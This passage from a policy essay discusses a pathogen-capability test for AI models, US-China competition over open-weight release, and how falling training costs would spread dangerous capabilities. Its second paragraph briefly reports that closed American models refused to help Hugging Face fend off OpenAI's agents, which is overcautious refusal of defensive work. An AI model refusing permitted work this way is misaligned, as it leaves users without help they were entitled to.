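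Suppose an American laboratory's model fails the pathogen test and the laboratory agrees not to release it. If Chinese developers publish the weights of a comparable model seven months later, the standard has delayed the danger by about that long. Governments could use the time to restrict sales of dangerous genetic material or prepare vaccines, so the delay is worth having. To get more than a delay, they would need China to accept the same test before open release.

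The Chinese government has reasons to resist limits on open models. These models help it win friends among countries that cannot build their own, and some of those countries see safety rules as a threat to their access. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Open models can also help defenders. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that closed American models had refused to help his company fight off OpenAI's agents, so it used an open Chinese model, Roytburg reports. A test that blocked only the few models with dangerous biological abilities would be easier for China to accept than a general limit on open release.

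Even if the United States and China agreed on a minimum standard, they could not keep dangerous AI abilities to themselves for long. Suppose training a model that can give dangerous help with a pathogen takes 10²⁵ operations today, and better algorithms cut this by a factor of three each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues used. After three years, training would take only about 3.7 × 10²³ operations. A cluster just small enough to escape the new American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies could perform these in about two weeks. Laboratories in many countries could then train such a model, and any of them could publish it. The United States and China would therefore have to bring in other governments within a few years, and those governments will be more willing to join if they have helped write the test.
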